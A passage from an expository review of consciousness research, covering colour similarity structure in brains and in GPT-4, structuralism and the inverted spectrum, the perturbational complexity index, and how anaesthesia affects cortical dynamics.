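In *The representation of object concepts across the brain* (2025), Loggia, Feibes and colleagues used functional MRI to scan two monkeys that had learned to associate particular shapes with particular colours. In V3, V4 and inferotemporal cortex, responses to six colours matched the geometry of colour space, but in V1 and prefrontal cortex they did not. As in the human study, decoding was most accurate in the earliest areas. The prefrontal result is weak evidence that the geometry is absent there, because functional MRI can miss differences between neurons that lie close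 together.

They found the match only after projecting the responses into a space they had fitted to separate the colours. They did not find it with a standard RSA. Their six colours were also evenly spaced around a circle, like the corners of a regular hexagon. A regular hexagon has 12 rotations and reflections that leave all distances unchanged, so a match between two hexagons shows that the order around the circle is the same, but without labels it can't show which colour is which.

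Loggia and colleagues also showed the monkeys colourless shapes while they held the associated colours in mind. In the front part of inferotemporal cortex and the neighbouring temporal pole, the responses to these shapes had the geometry of the associated colours. Responses in a brain area can therefore have the geometry of colour space when no colour is in view. It is unknown whether the monkeys imagined the colours or only remembered which answer was correct, so the geometry may not be specific to the experience of colour.

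A study by Bannert and Bartels suggests that different people's brains respond to colours in at least partly similar ways. They recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people viewing shades of red, green and yellow, then used patterns common to different brains to predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels told Science News, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that such findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

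None of these neural comparisons passes the constant-stimulus check, because colour experience changed only when the stimulus or the task did. Researchers could run the check by keeping the light from a patch fixed and changing its surroundings, which can alter the colour people see. If experience determines the geometry, the neural distances should change with the ratings.

### Structuralism about experience

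Structuralism about experience explains what experiences are largely through these relations. In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness* (2021), the philosophers Fink, Kob and Lyre apply a version of this view to neural correlates. They argue that some neural events merely happen to accompany an experience, and that a genuine correlate must also preserve the relations between experiences. V1 activity, as Brouwer and Heeger measured it, would fail this requirement for colour.

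The requirement rules out some descriptors but doesn't solve the problem of the two weighted sums in rivalry. Unseen faces resemble other faces in the same ways that seen faces do, so a sum that tracks the unseen image could have the same geometry as one that tracks the seen image.

On the stronger version, an experience's relations to other experiences make it what it is. The experience of red would be whatever occupies a certain position among all the others, much as a chess bishop is whatever piece moves in a certain way. Kleiner's *Mathematical models of consciousness* (2020) develops a general framework for describing experience mathematically. People can report that two colours look alike, but they cannot show anyone else the quality of either experience. A theory's labels for these qualities are therefore partly arbitrary, and exchanging them while keeping all the relations the same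 should not change the theory's content. For example, the corners of an equilateral triangle can be relabelled in six ways that preserve the distances between them, including the one that changes nothing, while a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 allows only that one.

Tsuchiya, Phillips and Saigo (2022) took up the same idea using category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies objects through their relations to one another. In *Enriched category as a model of qualia structure based on similarity judgements*, the objects are experiences and the relations are degrees of dissimilarity. The distance from any experience to itself must be zero, and a detour can't be shorter than the direct route:

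d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ d(x, z).

The distance from *x* to *y* may differ from the distance from *y* to *x*, which is useful if ratings depend on the order in which people see two colours. A theorem called the Yoneda lemma implies that the relations of an object to all the others determine it, up to an exchange with an equivalent object. For distances, it takes the form

d(x, y) = max over z of [d(z, y) − d(z, x)].

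The inequality means that no *z* can make the bracket larger than d(x, y), and choosing *z* = *x* makes it equal to d(x, y). So if two colours have the same distance from every colour, the distance between them is zero. A colour's list of distances therefore contains everything the structure specifies about it.

But the lemma does not remove the symmetries. In an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, corner A's distances to A, B and C are 0, 1 and 1, and corner B's are 1, 0 and 1. These lists differ only because the distances are given in a fixed order of corners. Without the labels, A and B are indistinguishable. Category theory gives structuralists a precise language for relations, but experiments are needed to find out whether colour space has such symmetries.

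### The inverted spectrum

John Locke described the best-known challenge to this view in the seventeenth century. One person might see ripe tomatoes the way another sees grass, and grass the way the other sees tomatoes. Both would still call tomatoes red, because both learned the word from red things. If the inversion also preserved every similarity between colours, the two people would give identical similarity ratings.

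Structuralists reply that colour space is too irregular for colours to be exchanged without changing the relations between them. The most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so exchanging them would change how colours relate in lightness. Gromov–Wasserstein alignment tests for such irregularities without using colour names. If exchanging reds with greens preserved the ratings exactly, which of the two matchings fitted better would depend on random noise, and about half of the alignments between typical groups should have come out reversed. In all 20 alignments, the matching rate was well above chance. The 20 pairs of groups drew on the same 426 people, so they are not 20 independent tests, but the results count against a perfect red–green symmetry in the ratings.

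Irregularity rules out inversions that rearrange familiar colours within the same space, but it leaves open the possibility of a person whose colour experiences have entirely different qualities related in the same way. According to the stronger version of structuralism, such a person is impossible because there is nothing more to a quality than its relations. People who find such a person conceivable will regard that reply as assuming its conclusion. Similarity ratings can't settle the disagreement because both sides predict the same ones.

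Kawakita and colleagues make a weaker claim. They conjecture that two people must have matching structures to have the same experiences, but they don't treat a match as sufficient.

The philosopher Keith Allen points to an uncomfortable consequence of the structuralist view that each colour is defined by its relations to all the others (Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*). If two people differ in how they see red, they also differ in how they see every other colour, because each is defined partly by its relation to red. A person with a slight red–green deficiency would then experience blue differently from everyone else. Structuralists can soften this by saying that experiences are more alike the more closely their relations match, but they would then need to say how close a match has to be.

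### What structure may leave unexplained

The philosopher David Chalmers raises a more general objection. Physics and neuroscience describe structure and dynamics, meaning how things are related and what they do. From such descriptions, one can derive only more structure and dynamics. Chalmers holds that what it is like to see red is something further, so no description of the brain can explain it. Philosophers call the distance between physical descriptions and experience the explanatory gap, a term Joseph Levine introduced in 1983. In *My Debate With Philip Goff* (Veit, 2026), Philip Goff defends a similar conclusion by appealing to what people know about consciousness "from the inside" and to the kind of explanation physical science can give.

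Proponents of the stronger version of structuralism hold that a complete description of the relations between experiences is a complete description of the experiences themselves. They attribute the sense that something is missing to how people think about their own minds. This view makes an explanation possible in principle, but it leaves open why relations among some brain states amount to experience when the same relations among entries in a spreadsheet don't.

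A structuralist can instead accept the gap and use the relations only to predict which experience someone has, given that the person is conscious. Chalmers does not object to this more modest aim, and has proposed that the structure of experience mirrors the structure of the information a person can use and report. A successful match would then provide a reliable law connecting brain activity to experience, but would not explain why the law holds.

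### A language model with human-like colour judgements

OpenAI's language model GPT-4 provides a practical test of what a matching structure can establish. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 rate the same 93 colours on the same scale from 0 to 7. The models received each colour as a hex code, a six-character code that specifies how much red, green and blue a screen should show. For comparison, the researchers calculated distances between the colours from their amounts of red, green and blue (RGB), and with a standard formula for perceived colour differences (LAB).

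| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

GPT-4 could not have produced its ratings just by calculating distances from the codes, because neither calculation aligned with the human structure. When a version of GPT-4 that accepts images was given patches of colour instead, the matching rate was only slightly lower.

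GPT-4's matching rate of 91.4%, compared with 51% between groups of people, does not show that GPT-4 agrees with people more than they agree with each other. The comparison with GPT-4 used the average ratings of all 426 people, with up to about 16 ratings per pair of colours, while each group of 128 had fewer than five per pair. Averaging more ratings reduces noise, which makes a close match easier to find.

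LAB scored low and did not align, even though the formula aims to predict how different two colours look to people with typical vision and its correlation with their ratings was nearly as high as GPT-4's. A failed match therefore need not mean that the underlying experiences differ. It can result from distortions in the distances, such as differences in how a scale treats very large contrasts.

Few structuralists would conclude from these ratings that GPT-4 experiences colour, and Kawakita and colleagues don't. In their 2025 study, they cite the result as a warning that matching structures are not sufficient evidence of matching experiences. Text written by people who see colours contains a lot of information about which colours look alike, and a model can learn these relations from it.

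One could reply that the relations must hold between a system's internal states, not just between its answers. Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal representations of colour. But this requirement may not exclude language models. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared the internal representations of colour words in models trained on text with a perceptual colour space, and found a significant correspondence.

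Structuralists might also demand that the structure include many more relations. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding relations between senses, such as how similar a musical tone is to a colour, because each additional relation narrows down what an experience could be. But a system that had learned enough about human judgements could reproduce those relations too. Structuralists' most defensible reply is that relations help to identify conscious content only in a system that other evidence has shown to be conscious. Structuralism then needs a separate descriptor for the conscious state.

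### Neurophenomenology: first-person descriptions alongside recordings

Similarity ratings reduce each pair of experiences to one number. Neurophenomenology, which Francisco Varela proposed in 1996, keeps more of the experience. Researchers train people to observe and describe what they experience, then use the descriptions to guide the analysis of brain recordings. In a 2002 experiment, Lutz, Lachaux, Martinerie and Varela repeatedly showed people a pattern of dots in which a three-dimensional shape gradually appeared. After each trial, the participants described how ready they had felt, using categories they had worked out during training, such as steady readiness or distraction. When the researchers sorted the trials by these descriptions, they found that patterns of synchrony between frontal EEG electrodes before the shape appeared differed between the categories.

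An ordinary analysis would have averaged these trials and treated the differences between them as noise, as the noise ceiling does for models of visual cortex. The stimulus was the same on every trial, so the experiment also meets the constant-stimulus check. It is less clear whether training makes people better at noticing their experience or teaches them what to report. Feeling ready also involves attention, not only experience.

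In a more recent method, temporal experience tracing, people look back on a session and graph how the intensity of each of several feelings, such as bliss or anxiety, changed over time. Lewis-Healey, Tagliazucchi and colleagues used it in *Breathwork-induced psychedelic experiences modulate neural dynamics* (2024). Fourteen beginners wore portable EEG devices at home while practising breathing exercises that can alter consciousness, for a total of 301 sessions of 20 to 60 minutes. The Lempel–Ziv complexity of the EEG tended to be higher when the traces indicated a psychedelic-like experience.

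Comparing moments within a session avoids some of the problems of comparing different drugs or people. But the participants drew their traces from memory. Vigorous breathing also changes blood carbon dioxide levels and tenses muscles whose electrical activity can reach the electrodes, so the complexity of the signal could rise along with the experience even if the two had no direct connection.

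## Stimulating the cortex and measuring the complexity of its response

Similarities between a person's experiences can help identify what they experience only if other evidence shows that the person is conscious. Researchers developed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) to provide that evidence for people who cannot respond. They send a magnetic pulse into the cortex, record the EEG response and measure how hard it is to compress. The person doesn't have to hear, understand or do anything.

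The index is based on the idea that each experience differs from a vast number of others and cannot be split into independent parts. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013), in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*, reasoned that a conscious brain should therefore respond to a pulse with activity that spreads across many areas but differs from one area to the next. This reasoning comes from integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's causal structure. *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience* (2026) gives another reason to use a pulse. Conscious and unconscious brains can have neural activity with much the same geometry but may still respond differently to a disturbance.

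### From a magnetic pulse to a grid of ones and zeros

In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic field, which induces an electric current in the cortex underneath. Casali and colleagues typically gave 150 to 250 pulses in a session and averaged the responses to them at each of 60 EEG electrodes. Activity unrelated to the pulse varies randomly from one response to the next, so averaging 150 responses makes it about 12 times smaller, while activity that follows every pulse in the same way remains.

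Each electrode picks up signals from a wide area, so software estimates which currents in the cortex produced the recorded voltages. Many arrangements would fit, so the software chooses one with little total current. A statistical test then picks out the currents that are too large to be background activity. The result is a grid with a row for each place in the cortex and a column for each moment in the first 300 milliseconds. An entry is 1 if the pulse caused significant activity at that place and moment, and 0 otherwise.

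### Compressing the grid

Lempel–Ziv complexity is the number of "words" into which an algorithm cuts a sequence of digits. The algorithm ends each word at the first digit that makes it different from every string that starts earlier in the sequence. Those earlier strings may overlap the word.

Take the string 0101010101. The first 0 is new, and so is the 1 after it. The other eight digits repeat these two, so the algorithm can copy all the way to the end:

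0 · 1 · 01010101 (3 words).

In 0001101001, the algorithm can copy the second and third zeros from the first, but the 1 after them makes a new word, 001. The next new words are 10 and 100, and one digit is left over:

0 · 001 · 10 · 100 · 1 (5 words).

Longer sequences contain more words whatever their pattern, so the index corrects for length. If the grid has L entries, a fraction *p* of them ones, and the algorithm finds *c* words,

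PCI = c log₂L / (L H), where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A long random sequence, such as a million coin flips, has about LH/log₂L words, so its PCI is close to 1. Ten digits are too few for this correction to work, and the second string would score 1.7. With a million digits, the alternating pattern still has only three words and scores 0.00006.

Dividing by the entropy H corrects for the amount of activity. If 5% of entries are ones, H is 0.29, and a random arrangement has 29% as many words as a random one with equal numbers of ones and zeros. After the division, both score about 1.

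PCI can be low for two reasons. If the response stays near the coil, most rows contain only 0s. Suppose one row in 20 contains a random pattern and the rest are blank. In a very large grid, PCI would be about 0.3, whereas the same number of 1s scattered randomly over the whole grid would score about 1. PCI is also low if many places switch on and off together, because the algorithm can copy one row from another. Casali and colleagues found both kinds of response in one sleeping volunteer, whose PCI was 0.51 when awake. In deep sleep without dreaming, the same pulse produced a brief local response with a PCI of 0.21. A stronger pulse set off a wave across much of the cortex, but PCI was only 0.23.

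### Setting a threshold

Casali and colleagues calculated PCI for 208 recording sessions in 52 people. Twenty of them had brain injuries and had come out of a coma. People in a vegetative state have periods of wakefulness but show only reflexes, while those in a minimally conscious state show some other behaviour, such as following an object with their eyes. People with locked-in syndrome are conscious but almost completely paralysed, and the two in this study communicated with vertical eye movements.

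| Condition | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy and awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Xenon | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Propofol, unresponsive | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Recovered from minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

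In healthy people, waking PCI values never overlapped with those from non-REM sleep or anaesthesia. Neither the location nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected waking values. Under a lower dose of propofol, when the volunteers responded only to loud calls or prodding, PCI was between 0.34 and 0.42.

Nobody can check directly whether an unresponsive patient is conscious. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) therefore set a threshold for this index using 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, including some with brain injuries. The best threshold separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error. The usual threshold is 0.31, according to *Segregated brain state during hypnosis* (2021).

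The researchers chose the threshold to fit those 150 people, so the results in new patients are a better test than its perfect accuracy in the original group. PCI was above the threshold in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) and in 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not reveal.

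*Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (2020) reports very similar results with the same threshold in an independent sample of 24 patients. PCI exceeded the threshold in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and 4 of 11 in a vegetative state. Across both studies, about a quarter of the vegetative patients had values above it. These patients may be conscious, or the index may be wrong about some of them. Its accuracy in people who can report their experience does not settle this, because their brains are mostly less damaged.

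A low value is harder to interpret than a high one. A pulse aimed at damaged cortex may produce little response even if the rest of the brain is working normally, so researchers stimulate several sites and use brain scans to avoid lesions. The replication took each patient's highest value. This reduces the risk of missing a conscious patient but increases the risk of classifying an unconscious patient as conscious. If an unconscious patient had a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold at one site, the chance of exceeding it at one or more of four independent sites would be about 19%.

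### Dreaming sleep and ketamine

Casali and colleagues recorded one volunteer through every stage of sleep. PCI was 0.39 as the volunteer fell asleep and 0.46 in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The volunteer reported a dream on waking from REM sleep. The theory predicts this result, though it comes from only one person. If PCI measured only responsiveness, it would have been low in REM sleep.

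In the 2015 experiment, Sarasso and colleagues found an average PCI of 0.44 (range 0.35 to 0.55) in the volunteers who dreamed under ketamine, close to the 0.48 they had when awake. PCI fell to 0.24 in the volunteers who received propofol and to 0.17 in six others who received xenon. None of the xenon group described an experience, although one had a vague impression of having felt something just before waking.

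Propofol and xenon lowered PCI in different ways. Under propofol, the response faded without leaving the stimulated area, whereas under xenon a large slow wave spread across the cortex and different areas responded in much the same way. A measure of how far activity spreads would therefore have been higher under xenon than under ketamine.

The ketamine results show that PCI can stay high when people are unresponsive. They are weaker evidence that PCI tracks experience, because only the ketamine group dreamed.

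### When stimulated neurons fall silent

Recordings from single neurons may explain why the response becomes so simple. In deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, neurons across the cortex alternate between Up states, in which they receive a lot of input and fire, and Down states, in which their voltage drops and they stop firing. *Multiscale dynamical characterization of cortical brain states* (Sanchez-Vives, Manasanch et al., 2025) describes this slow oscillation as the cortex's default pattern. It occurs even in slices of cortex kept alive in a dish, so it doesn't depend on input from the rest of the brain. It requires neurons that excite one another and some form of adaptation, in which sustained firing makes the neurons less excitable until the activity collapses.

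In a brain prone to Down states, a pulse can trigger one. Suppose area A excites area B, which excites area C and sends signals back to A. If B fires briefly after the pulse and then falls silent, it sends nothing more to C or A. Activity soon resumes, but it no longer depends on the pulse, so it disappears from the average.

Researchers can measure when this dependence ends by checking whether a rhythm in the EEG is at the same point in its cycle after every pulse. If φᵣ is its phase on trial *r*, and there are *n* trials, phase-locking is

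|(1/n) Σ exp(iφᵣ)|.

It is 1 if the phase is the same on every trial and 0 if the phases are evenly spread around the cycle. For two trials a quarter of a cycle apart, it is 0.71.

Arena, Comolatti and colleagues applied this measure to rats in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* (2021). They delivered the pulses through an electrode in the motor cortex and recorded the EEG from 16 screws in the skull. Under propofol and sevoflurane, activity between 20 and 40 Hz dropped after the pulse, and then phase-locking declined. This order fits the explanation that a silence in neural firing interrupts the chain of activity, but Arena and colleagues inferred the silence from the EEG without recording individual neurons.

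Different drugs may produce the silence in different ways. Sarasso and colleagues suggest that propofol strengthens inhibition, which causes local Down states that stop the response from spreading. Xenon makes it easier for potassium to leave neurons, which could push much of the cortex into a Down state at once. Brain injury can have a similar effect. Rosanova, Fecchio and colleagues found such silent periods in patients who were awake but unresponsive (*Sleep-like cortical OFF-periods disrupt causality and complexity in the brain*, 2018).

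Signals can also fail inside a single neuron. Kordas (2026), in *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, describes experiments in mice on the large neurons of layer 5, which carry much of the cortex's output. Exciting the far ends of these neurons' branches made the cells fire strongly in awake mice, but not in anaesthetised ones. This link between the branches and the cell's firing required, among other things, input from the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain.

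### Recording neurons and EEG together

In *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023) recorded the EEG and the spikes of hundreds of neurons at once. They placed 30 electrodes on each mouse's skull and inserted up to three Neuropixels probes, thin needles with 384 recording sites each, into the cortex and thalamus. They stimulated the cortex directly with brief electrical pulses, first while the mouse was awake and then under isoflurane.

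When an awake mouse received a pulse in the deep layers of the cortex, nearby neurons fired within 25 milliseconds, fell silent for about 125 milliseconds and then fired again. The EEG peaked at about 25 and 180 milliseconds, matching the two rounds of firing. Under isoflurane, the second round of firing and the second EEG peak disappeared.

Neurons in the thalamus went through the same sequence, and their timing suggests that they restarted the cortex. After the pulse, cortical neurons fired first, at about 4 milliseconds, and thalamic neurons followed at about 11. In the second round, thalamic neurons fired first, at about 148 milliseconds, and cortical neurons followed at about 184. Many of the thalamic neurons fired in bursts, which these cells tend to do after a period of silence. In all 13 mice tested, the second EEG peak was larger on trials when more thalamic neurons burst. Claar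 and colleagues conclude that the bursts are necessary for the late response, but they did not block the bursts, so the evidence is indirect.

To measure complexity they used PCI-ST, a variant of PCI that counts how often the main components of the response switch between states. It doesn't require estimating the currents in the cortex, and it can exceed 1. *Utilization of Single-Pulse Transcranial-Evoked Potentials in Neurological and Psychiatric Clinical Practice* (2024) reports that it performs much like the original PCI in people and takes far less time to compute. In the mice, PCI-ST averaged 45.5 when they were awake and 16.5 under isoflurane. It also varied with the depth of the electrode, averaging 52.7 in awake mice for pulses in the deep layers and 35.6 for pulses near the surface, which seldom engaged the thalamus.

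These results complicate the explanation based on Down states. In awake mice, the cortex also fell silent for more than a tenth of a second after a pulse, yet the overall response was complex. So a silent period in the stimulated area need not end the chain of effects, because another part of the brain can restart it. In mice, loss of complexity may depend as much on whether the thalamus restarts the cortex as on whether the cortex falls silent.

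The recordings also show that a widespread EEG response does not mean that neurons are firing everywhere. In the first 25 milliseconds, pulses activated an average of 17.8% of neurons in the stimulated area but only 0.5% in other cortical areas. Yet stimulating the deep layers produced clear electrical responses in those other areas.

Complexity also varies under anaesthesia. Claar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which it fell steadily in mice as the isoflurane concentration rose from 0.1% to 1.16%. Ketamine has given less consistent results in rats than in people. In Arena and colleagues' experiment, it lowered complexity to intermediate values. *Capacity for consciousness under ketamine anaesthesia* (2022) reanalyses some of those recordings and reports no significant fall at the lighter of two doses, but its sample was smaller. In both wakefulness and light ketamine anaesthesia,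 complexity built up again after an initial decline, as expected if activity restarted after a pause, though it is unknown whether the anaesthetised rats were dreaming.

### Complexity without a pulse

Delivering the pulses and cleaning up the recordings takes special equipment, so many researchers compute complexity from spontaneous EEG instead. They usually write a 1 whenever a channel's amplitude is above its average and a 0 otherwise, and then apply the Lempel–Ziv algorithm. *Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (2015) reports that such measures decrease during propofol anaesthesia.

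Sarasso, Casali and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and complexity*, found 182 studies that applied complexity-related measures to human brain signals. In every study that compared the presence and absence of consciousness, complexity was higher when consciousness was present. This agreement across methods is impressive, though studies in which a measure failed may be less likely to be published. Later exceptions include the results of Casey's group under dexmedetomidine and those of Bajwa and colleagues under propofol.

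Another weakness of spontaneous complexity is that electrical noise or tense muscles can raise the Lempel–Ziv score, which is highest for pure randomness. PCI largely avoids this problem by averaging, which mostly cancels out noise unrelated to the pulse. *Sleep disrupts complex spiking dynamics in the neocortex and hippocampus* (2023) avoids interference from muscle activity by measuring the complexity of spiking itself, and reports that sleep disrupts this complexity.

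The two kinds of measure also behave differently as the dose of ketamine changes. According to *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026), doses too low to cause anaesthesia raise spontaneous complexity above its waking level. At anaesthetic doses, spontaneous complexity swings between lower and higher values before settling near the waking level. Psychedelics have a similar effect to low doses of ketamine, and *Differential effects of propofol and ketamine on critical brain dynamics* (2020) cites studies that link psychedelic states to complex brain activity. This may only mean that brain activity has become less predictable, so it doesn't show that someone on a psychedelic is more conscious than someone who is sober, though their experiences may be richer or more varied.

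Changes in the EEG spectrum could explain part of these results. When slow waves dominate, the signal stays above or below its average for longer, so the ones and zeros come in long runs that compress well. Complexity then falls even if nothing else about the activity changes. Researchers can test for this by scrambling the timing of each frequency while keeping its power the same. If the scrambled signal is as complex as the real one, the complexity measure gives no information beyond what is in the spectrum.

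Slow waves alone cannot explain PCI. Ketamine increased slow activity in Sarasso and colleagues' volunteers, but their PCI stayed high. Slow waves are also an unreliable sign of unconsciousness. Sarasso, Casali and colleagues list people who had large slow waves while conscious, including some who had taken atropine and some children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder.

The slope of the EEG spectrum is a more serious alternative to PCI. In *The spectral exponent of the resting EEG indexes the presence of consciousness*, Colombo, Napolitani and colleagues (2019) reanalysed the recordings from the propofol, xenon and ketamine experiment. The slope steepened markedly under propofol and xenon but stayed near its waking value under ketamine, and it correlated with PCI. In these volunteers, a few minutes of resting EEG could therefore provide much the same information as the pulses. PCI's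 main advantage is that researchers have tested one fixed threshold in separate samples of brain-injured patients.

### What the index tracks

PCI contains almost no information about conscious content. Casali and colleagues sort the rows of the grid by how much activity each contains, so the score does not depend on which part of the cortex a row came from. Someone looking at a face and someone listening to music could have the same PCI. PCI therefore cannot replace the population states that distinguish one percept from another, though this does not count against it as a descriptor of the conscious state.

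The PCI threshold is only as reliable as the judgements of who was conscious. In the 2013 study, anaesthetised volunteers counted as unconscious because they did not respond. The 2016 study used reports, which cannot distinguish a forgotten experience from no experience. Sarasso and colleagues think it unlikely that all 12 of their volunteers forgot their dreams after propofol or xenon, but Bajwa and colleagues' results from waking people from lighter propofol sedation give reason to doubt this. If forgotten experiences are common under deeper anaesthesia, a PCI below 0.31 shows only that someone is unlikely to report an experience later.

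Arousal is another possible explanation. PCI can be low in vegetative patients who are awake and high in people under ketamine who cannot be roused, so it does not simply measure wakefulness. It may still vary with arousal among conscious animals. In eight of Claar and colleagues' mice, PCI-ST averaged 55.2 when they sat still, 39.9 when they ran on a wheel and 14.0 under isoflurane. Thalamic bursts were also rarer during running. A running mouse is probably no less conscious than a resting one, so lower complexity need not mean less consciousness, at least in mice.

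Connection to the surroundings raises a similar problem. Kordas describes studies that woke people repeatedly from sleep and sedation, in which EEG measures once regarded as signs of unconsciousness also varied with whether people were aware of their surroundings. None of the measures tested was specific to experience. A separate study of 160 men found that, under three anaesthetics, metabolism in the thalamus distinguished those who were connected to their surroundings from those who were not, but under a form of ketamine it did not. PCI does better than these measures in one respect, because it stayed high in people who were dreaming under ketamine and unaware of their surroundings.

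The magnetic pulse disturbs the cortex to measure its complexity but does not lastingly change that complexity, so it does not by itself satisfy the intervention check. Anaesthetics do change complexity, but they also change inhibition, arousal, memory and much else. A stronger test would restore complex responses in an anaesthetised person without reversing the drug's other effects, and then see whether experience returned.

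## Anaesthesia: the stability of brain dynamics

PCI measures how varied the cortex's response to a pulse is. Researchers can also measure how long the response lasts. Brain activity is stable if disturbances fade quickly, less stable if they fade slowly, and unstable if they grow. Several research groups think a conscious state is a dynamical regime, meaning it depends on how activity changes over time and not on any one pattern of activity. On this view, an anaesthetic could remove consciousness by making activity either too stable or not stable enough. Different groups have found evidence for each, even with the same drug.

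### How long a disturbance lasts

Suppose a sound pushes the activity of a brain area above its usual level, and the excess shrinks by 10% every 10 milliseconds. Half of it is left after about 66 milliseconds. If it shrinks by only 3% every 10 milliseconds, it takes about 228 milliseconds to halve. In general, if a fraction *a* remains after each step of length Δt,

half-life = Δt × ln 2 / (−ln a).

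The half-life grows without limit as *a* approaches 1. At exactly 1, the edge of instability, the disturbance never fades, and above 1 it grows.

Two connected areas have two such fractions. Suppose each area keeps 70% of its activity from one step to the next and also receives 20% of the other's. If a disturbance raises activity in both areas by 1 unit, each is still up by 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 a step later. If it raises one area by 1 and lowers the other by 1, each deviation shrinks to 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. These two patterns are the system's modes, with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Every other disturbance is a mixture of the two.

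If each area instead receives 27% of the other's activity, the eigenvalues become 0.97 and 0.43. A disturbance that the areas share then lasts more than three times as long, while one that moves their activity in opposite directions fades faster. The system would therefore appear less stable to someone who measured only the first mode and more stable to someone who measured only the second.

Modes can also oscillate as they fade, and their eigenvalues are then complex numbers. The eigenvalue's magnitude is the fraction of the amplitude that remains after each time step, and its angle is how far the oscillation moves through its cycle in that step. For example, with 10-millisecond steps, an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.97 and angle 36 degrees describes a 10 Hz oscillation whose amplitude halves every 228 milliseconds.

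### Estimating stability from a few electrodes

Electrodes pick up only a tiny part of the brain's activity, which makes its stability hard to estimate. In *Propofol anesthesia destabilizes neural dynamics across cortex* (2024), Eisen, Kozachkov and colleagues introduced a method for estimating stability from such partial recordings, called Delayed Linear Analysis for Stability Estimation (DeLASE).

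The method first adds delayed copies of the signals. A photograph of a pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is moving, and a second photograph from a moment earlier supplies the missing information. In the same way, past values of the recorded signals carry information about variables that nobody recorded. If xₜ is the list of voltages at time *t*, DeLASE works with the longer list

hₜ = (xₜ, xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₚ₊₁).

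It then reduces these lists to their strongest patterns, vₜ, and finds the matrix A for which A vₜ best predicts vₜ₊₁. This linear model can approximate the brain's nonlinear dynamics because, by a theorem, a nonlinear system can be rewritten exactly as a linear one with infinitely many variables. The delayed copies serve as a finite approximation of those variables. The researchers choose the number of delays and patterns by trying many combinations and penalising models with more parameters.

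Finally, DeLASE converts the fitted model back into a rule for the original signals, in which their rate of change depends on their past values:

dx/dt = Σᵢ Bᵢ x(t − iΔt).

A disturbance that grows or fades as exp(λt) satisfies this rule only for certain values of λ, the solutions of

det(λI − Σᵢ Bᵢ exp(−λiΔt)) = 0.

These solutions play the role of eigenvalues. The real part of λ is the rate at which the disturbance grows or fades, so −10.5 per second corresponds to a half-life of 66 milliseconds, and −3.05 per second to about 228 milliseconds. The imaginary part gives the frequency. There are infinitely many solutions, so Eisen and colleagues use an algorithm to approximate some of them and concentrate on the 10% with the largest real parts, which are the slowest to fade.

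To check the method, they simulated random networks of 1,024 units and gave DeLASE the activity of only 10. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.993 with the networks' true stability, compared with 0.714 for a vector autoregressive (VAR) model that predicted each step from the previous one alone. On recordings from monkeys, the DeLASE model was the only one tested that predicted the next millisecond of activity better than assuming that nothing would change.

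### Propofol in macaques

Eisen and colleagues applied DeLASE to local field potentials recorded from two macaques before, during and after propofol. The roughly 250 electrodes were in the auditory cortex, the posterior parietal cortex and two frontal areas, one of which helps to control gaze. The researchers fitted a new model to every 15 seconds of data.

Under propofol, disturbances faded more slowly in all four areas of both monkeys. When the researchers treated the areas as a single system, the timescales were nearly twice as long as before the drug, enough to lengthen a half-life of 66 milliseconds to about 130. The timescales moved back towards their waking values after the monkeys opened their eyes. Eisen and colleagues call this slower recovery destabilisation, although activity did not run out of control.

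Responses to sounds gave a more direct test. The monkeys heard a tone for 500 milliseconds and felt a brief puff of air 500 milliseconds after it ended. When they were awake, average activity returned to its baseline before the puff arrived. Under propofol, it was still returning in slow, shrinking loops when the puff came. Doubling the timescale can have this effect. If a disturbance halves every 150 milliseconds, 10% is left when the puff arrives, but if it halves every 300 milliseconds, 31% is left.

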